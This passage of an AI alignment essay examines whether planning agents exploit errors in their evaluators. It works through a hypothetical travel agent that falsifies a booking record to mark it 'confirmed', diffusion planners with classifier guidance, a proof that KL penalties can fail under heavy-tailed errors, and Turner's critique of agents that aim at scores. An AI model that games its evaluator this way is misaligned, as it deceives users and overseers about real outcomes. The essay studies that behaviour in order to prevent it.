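These examples are consistent. Blue diamonds were present in training, so the evaluator's high scores for them could shape the policy, while counterfeit money was absent. Whether a policy picks up an evaluator's error therefore depends on whether training plans trigger that error or a similar one. In the travel company's case, no past booking involved a falsified record, but the evaluator may well have trained the planner to treat a record marked "confirmed" as the goal. The planner would then only need to discover that it can write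 "confirmed" itself.

A related argument is that correcting the evaluator may leave bad habits in the policy. Suppose that every 100 training steps the policy finds a trick that the evaluator overrates, and that people need about 50 steps to correct the evaluator. During those 50 steps, the policy receives reward for trying odd tricks. The correction stops the reward, but it changes only the evaluator, so nothing penalises the habit. The habit could therefore survive until deployment, where it would meet errors that nobody has corrected. The critic replied that the habits which lead to real diamonds receive reward all the time, so the occasional trick would steadily lose influence. Neither participant had data on which effect is larger.

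### The analogy with faces

In 2022, Katja Grace published counterarguments to the case for catastrophic risk from AI, and a parallel discussion grew out of them. She pointed to image generators, which produce convincing human faces although nobody can write down what makes an image a face. She argued that if models can learn something so complicated from examples, they might learn human values well enough too.

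The usual objection is that generating a typical face is a different task from judging whether an image shows a face when that image has been optimised to score well. An image that maximises a classifier's "face" score looks nothing like a person. An agent that pursues high scores would be searching as the program that made that image did, rather than producing typical examples as a face generator does.

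Defenders of the analogy answered that nobody builds image generators that way, because it does not work, and that nobody has to build planners that way either. One LessWrong participant described a test that involves drawing 10,000 images from a good face generator and keeping the five that an ordinary, easily fooled classifier scores highest. The participant bet that all five would still be faces. An enormous number of images would fool the classifier, but the generator almost never produces one, so filtering its output does not find them.

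The bet is plausible, but faces are an easy case for it. Nearly every image from a face generator is a face, so selection has almost no bad samples to pick, whereas a plan generator's ordinary output includes many failures. The experiment by Yu and colleagues is a closer parallel. On one set of questions, accuracy fell to a tenth of its best value when the evaluator chose among 512 answers. That is only 9 bits of selection, and nobody had trained the generator against the evaluator.

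A generator that stays close to typical plans also gives up quality, since someone who asks for an excellent essay does not want a typical one. This matters little for faces, because a typical face is what the user wanted. A critic of the analogy predicted that it would matter a great deal elsewhere. The critic expected that if developers trained an image generator on every kind of picture except faces and then steered it with a face classifier, the results would be nightmarish, or hard to obtain at all. By the same reasoning, a planner held close to past behaviour could not carry out plans very different from anything people have done.

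The travel company's cheap itinerary through a small airport shows how much an agent might lose if it is restricted to realistic plans. One employee in a thousand books this itinerary, so 10,000 samples from a faithful generator contain about ten copies, and the evaluator can choose it. An itinerary that nobody has thought of may be far less probable than plan D, in which case the restriction excludes it.

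Defenders replied that the generator need not be limited to human behaviour, because it can retrain on its own world model's predictions and learn plans that are new but still feasible. They accepted that this would take the evaluator outside its training data and proposed improving the generator and evaluator together. That proposal leads back to co-training and retraining on exploits, which have the problems described in the previous sections.

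### Planning with a diffusion model

The defender of the face analogy was thinking of a planner that uses a *diffusion model*. Such a model learns to remove random noise added to real examples. It then generates something new by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In 2022 Janner and colleagues applied this procedure to plans by training a diffusion model on recorded trajectories. Their model produced all the states and actions of a plan together instead of choosing one action after another.

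Such a model produces typical plans. To obtain good ones, Janner and colleagues trained an evaluator to predict a trajectory's total reward, even when the trajectory was noisy. At each denoising step, the program shifts the unfinished plan slightly to raise the predicted reward. The agent then carries out the first action of the finished plan, observes the result and plans again. The method is called *classifier guidance*, after its use in image generation, where the guiding network is a classifier.

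The direction of each step combines two gradients, roughly

$$\nabla_h \log g(h) + w\,\nabla_h R(h).$$

The first term pulls the plan towards realism and the other towards a high score. Their sum is the gradient of $\log\left(g(h)\,e^{wR(h)}\right)$, so guided diffusion aims at the same distribution as the generator that the developer rewards for high scores. (It is only approximately the same in practice, because the steps are finite and the evaluator has to judge noisy plans.)

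This matters for the claim in the discussion that one can apply any amount of optimisation to a diffusion model without doing anything like maximising the score. The claim is correct for a model without guidance, but with guidance, whether it holds depends on $w$. A guided planner with the figures above would almost never produce plan D at $w = 10$, but usually would at $w = 25$. A critic made much the same point, comparing guidance to reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the original distribution.

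The defender's better argument is that a diffusion planner would fail differently from a search that ignores realism. Such a search produces a plan that makes no sense and probably achieves nothing, the equivalent of a grotesque face. A diffusion planner with a weak evaluator would produce a coherent and feasible but bad plan, the equivalent of a lifelike picture of a corpse when the user asked for a happy person. The defender thought this second failure was the right one to worry about, but was reassured that classifiers could recognise images very well long before generators could draw them. Judging plans may likewise turn out to be easier than making realistic ones.

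Plan D is a failure of this kind. Changing a database entry is an ordinary action that always succeeds, so no feasibility test would reject the plan. Keeping a planner's output realistic therefore gives no protection unless falsified records are also rare in the planner's training data.

Lee, Kim and Choi proposed an automatic test for unrealistic plans from diffusion planners in 2023. It adds noise to a finished plan, has the model remove the noise, and measures how far the restored plan is from the original. A realistic plan comes back nearly unchanged, while an infeasible one tends to change a lot. A second network learns to predict this difference and steers the planner away from plans where it is large. The test measures how similar a plan is to those the generator was trained on. It would probably flag plan D if the training data contained no falsified records, but it would flag an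 excellent new itinerary for the same reason.

### Why a penalty for unusual plans can fail

Developers who train a planner on scores often subtract a penalty for leaving the original generator's distribution. With $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the planner's policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\left[R(h)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, g).$$

The penalty seems to combine the benefits of search with the safety of staying realistic, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that it can fail completely if the evaluator's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are more common than under any exponential distribution.

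A simple construction shows why. Let the score be the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. The policy acts like the original generator most of the time, but with a small probability $a$ it picks one of the generator's plans whose error exceeds some large value $t$. The following steps give the cost and the benefit:

1. The KL divergence is at most $a \log\left(1/P(Z > t)\right)$, where $P(Z > t)$ is how often the original generator produces such an error.
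2. The average score rises by at least about $a\,t$.
3. The average quality does not change, because $X$ is independent of $Z$ and selecting for large errors tells the policy nothing about quality.

If the divergence may not exceed a budget $\varepsilon$, the policy can set $a = \varepsilon / \log\left(1/P(Z > t)\right)$, and the score rises by about

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,t}{\log\left(1/P(Z > t)\right)}.$$

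Whether the gain from evaluator errors is bounded depends on whether $t$ grows faster than $\log(1/P(Z > t))$. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, with $P(Z > t) = 1/t^2$, and the budget is 0.1 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ the logarithm is 27.6, so the policy can pick a plan with an error that large 0.36% of the time, which raises its average score by about 3,600. This gain grows without limit as $t$ increases. If the errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, no policy within the same budget can gain more than 0.45 from them.

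A stronger penalty doesn't help in the heavy-tailed case. For any $\beta$, the objective changes by about $a\left(t - \beta\log(1/P(Z > t))\right)$, and a large enough $t$ makes this arbitrarily large. The penalty fails because KL divergence is an average, so it stays small when a policy behaves normally in 99.6% of cases and does something extraordinary in the rest.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the paper instead concludes that loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy achieve higher quality. Its tests of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors. The theorem therefore describes a way the penalty could fail, but this failure is not known to affect current evaluators. Real scores also usually have an upper limit, which rules out unlimited gains, though a high limit still allows large ones.

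The theorem optimistically assumes that errors are independent of quality, which would make overrated plans no worse than average. Plan D is overrated and also far worse than average, so a policy that picked it 0.36% of the time would do real damage. Best-of-N gives a stronger guarantee against this than a KL penalty because it limits how much more likely any single plan can become, which a KL penalty does not do.

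### Turner's case against aiming at a grade

Alex Turner rejects the second premise instead of the third. Turner and Baker's objection, introduced at the start, is to an agent whose main aim is a high score. Turner later argued that such an agent has a different goal from the agent its designers wanted, not a slightly flawed version of the same goal. For example, an agent might want high *estimates* of how many diamonds a plan yields, instead of wanting diamonds. Two people who disagree about whether pink or white diamonds are better would both make diamonds if they had great power, but this agent would make whatever produces high estimates.

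Turner illustrates his objection with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing what she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. If he cares about her judgment, he gains by fooling his mental model of her, but if he cares about working hard, he gains nothing from fooling it, even though he still compares a few plans and picks the one that seems best to him. Turner's objection therefore applies to agents that plan in order to get a high score, not to every agent that plans and scores its plans.

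Turner also argues that a system wastes effort if one part searches for inputs that exploit another part's errors while the other part works to resist them. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter. He made an exception for agents that choose among a small number of possible actions, where adversarial inputs should be manageable.

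The most important of his critics' replies is that instilling a value directly can go wrong in a similar way. If developers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds during training and reward the agent for making them, the agent will come to value the pictures and pursue them with all its ability. Similarly, the boy in the example might come to value difficult work, enrol in ever harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. In both designs, people supply information about what is good, that information shapes which plans the agent selects, and any error in it grows with the strength of the selection. Comparing the designs fairly would therefore require determining which error is smaller.

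Turner answered that an agent's values do not have to be perfect, because nothing in the agent searches for their flaws. A person can love their mother without a perfect concept of love. An agent that cares about diamonds wants to avoid mistaking something else for them, whereas an agent that cares about evaluations looks for such mistakes.

The critic was not persuaded and described a case in which the difference seems to disappear, because the agent acts much like a planner probing an evaluator. An agent that values diamonds runs a fleet of diamond factories and thinks of a process that saves energy but adds impurities, so it has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one. At that scale even a 0.001% saving matters a lot, so the agent keeps looking for energy-saving processes whose products are borderline diamonds, and it must spend effort making its concept of a diamond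 precise.

The example shows that an agent can put pressure on a concept without wanting to exploit it, but not that the pressure is as strong as when the agent does want to. The diamond-maker would reject a process if it learned that the product was fake, while an agent that wants high evaluations would have no reason to. How much protection this difference gives depends on whether the diamond-maker can tell that the product is fake, and it has no motive to correct an error that the developers instilled.

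Critics also doubted that considering only two or three plans is enough to make an agent safe, since safety then depends on how the agent generated them, and even a single proposal can be dangerous if it is strongly optimised. Another critic pointed out that people fairly often invent cults and destructive ideologies while sincerely trying to answer hard questions, even though their search is modest by the standards of a powerful AI. A capable agent might need to search as much as a whole society does, and would come across dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner accepted that people fall for bad ideas, but thought that in most cases other people had deliberately spread the ideas or the ideas had evolved to spread.

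The last disagreement is about whether agents that search for the best-scoring plan outperform agents that don't. If they do, developers will be under pressure to build them. Turner expected them to do worse, because searching through plans that exploit the agent's own judgment wastes effort. The measurements of overoptimisation fit neither view completely, since moderate search usually helped and stronger search often undid the gain.

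### Which premises experiments could decide

A developer can, at least in principle, measure how often a realistic generator produces overrated plans by sampling plans, checking them with a measure independent of the evaluator, and counting the overrated ones. If $n$ sampled plans contain no failure of a given kind, its true frequency is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that plan D is rarer than one in a million therefore takes about 3 million checked plans. This may be practical for coding tasks with good tests, but not for travel bookings that someone must check with an airline. The developer can save effort by checking only the highest-scoring plans, since those are the ones the agent would choose.

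The size of the evaluator's errors is harder to establish. A test sample can show that errors are light-tailed only within the range it covers, and a planner may search beyond that range. The estimate is most useful for best-of-N, where the agent samples no more plans than the test sample contains.

An experiment could also test whether a planner will exploit errors it never encountered in training. The company could train an agent in a simulator where the booking record is read-only, then make the record writable and count how often the agent falsifies it. Repeating this with agents that search for high scores, agents trained on scores, and agents trained only to imitate would directly test the LessWrong critic's claim. Policies trained with current reinforcement learning already find errors within reach of their ordinary behaviour. For example, one language model learned within 100 steps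 to write a single empty sentence. Such results are weaker evidence about exploits that require a new idea.

Turner's claim is the hardest to test because it concerns what an agent is aiming at. Two agents with different aims may behave identically until they face a situation in which good results and high scores require different actions, and an experimenter has to create that situation without the agent having trained on it. Even a clear result for today's agents would not show whether much more capable agents, which can consider more plans, would keep avoiding the evaluator's errors.
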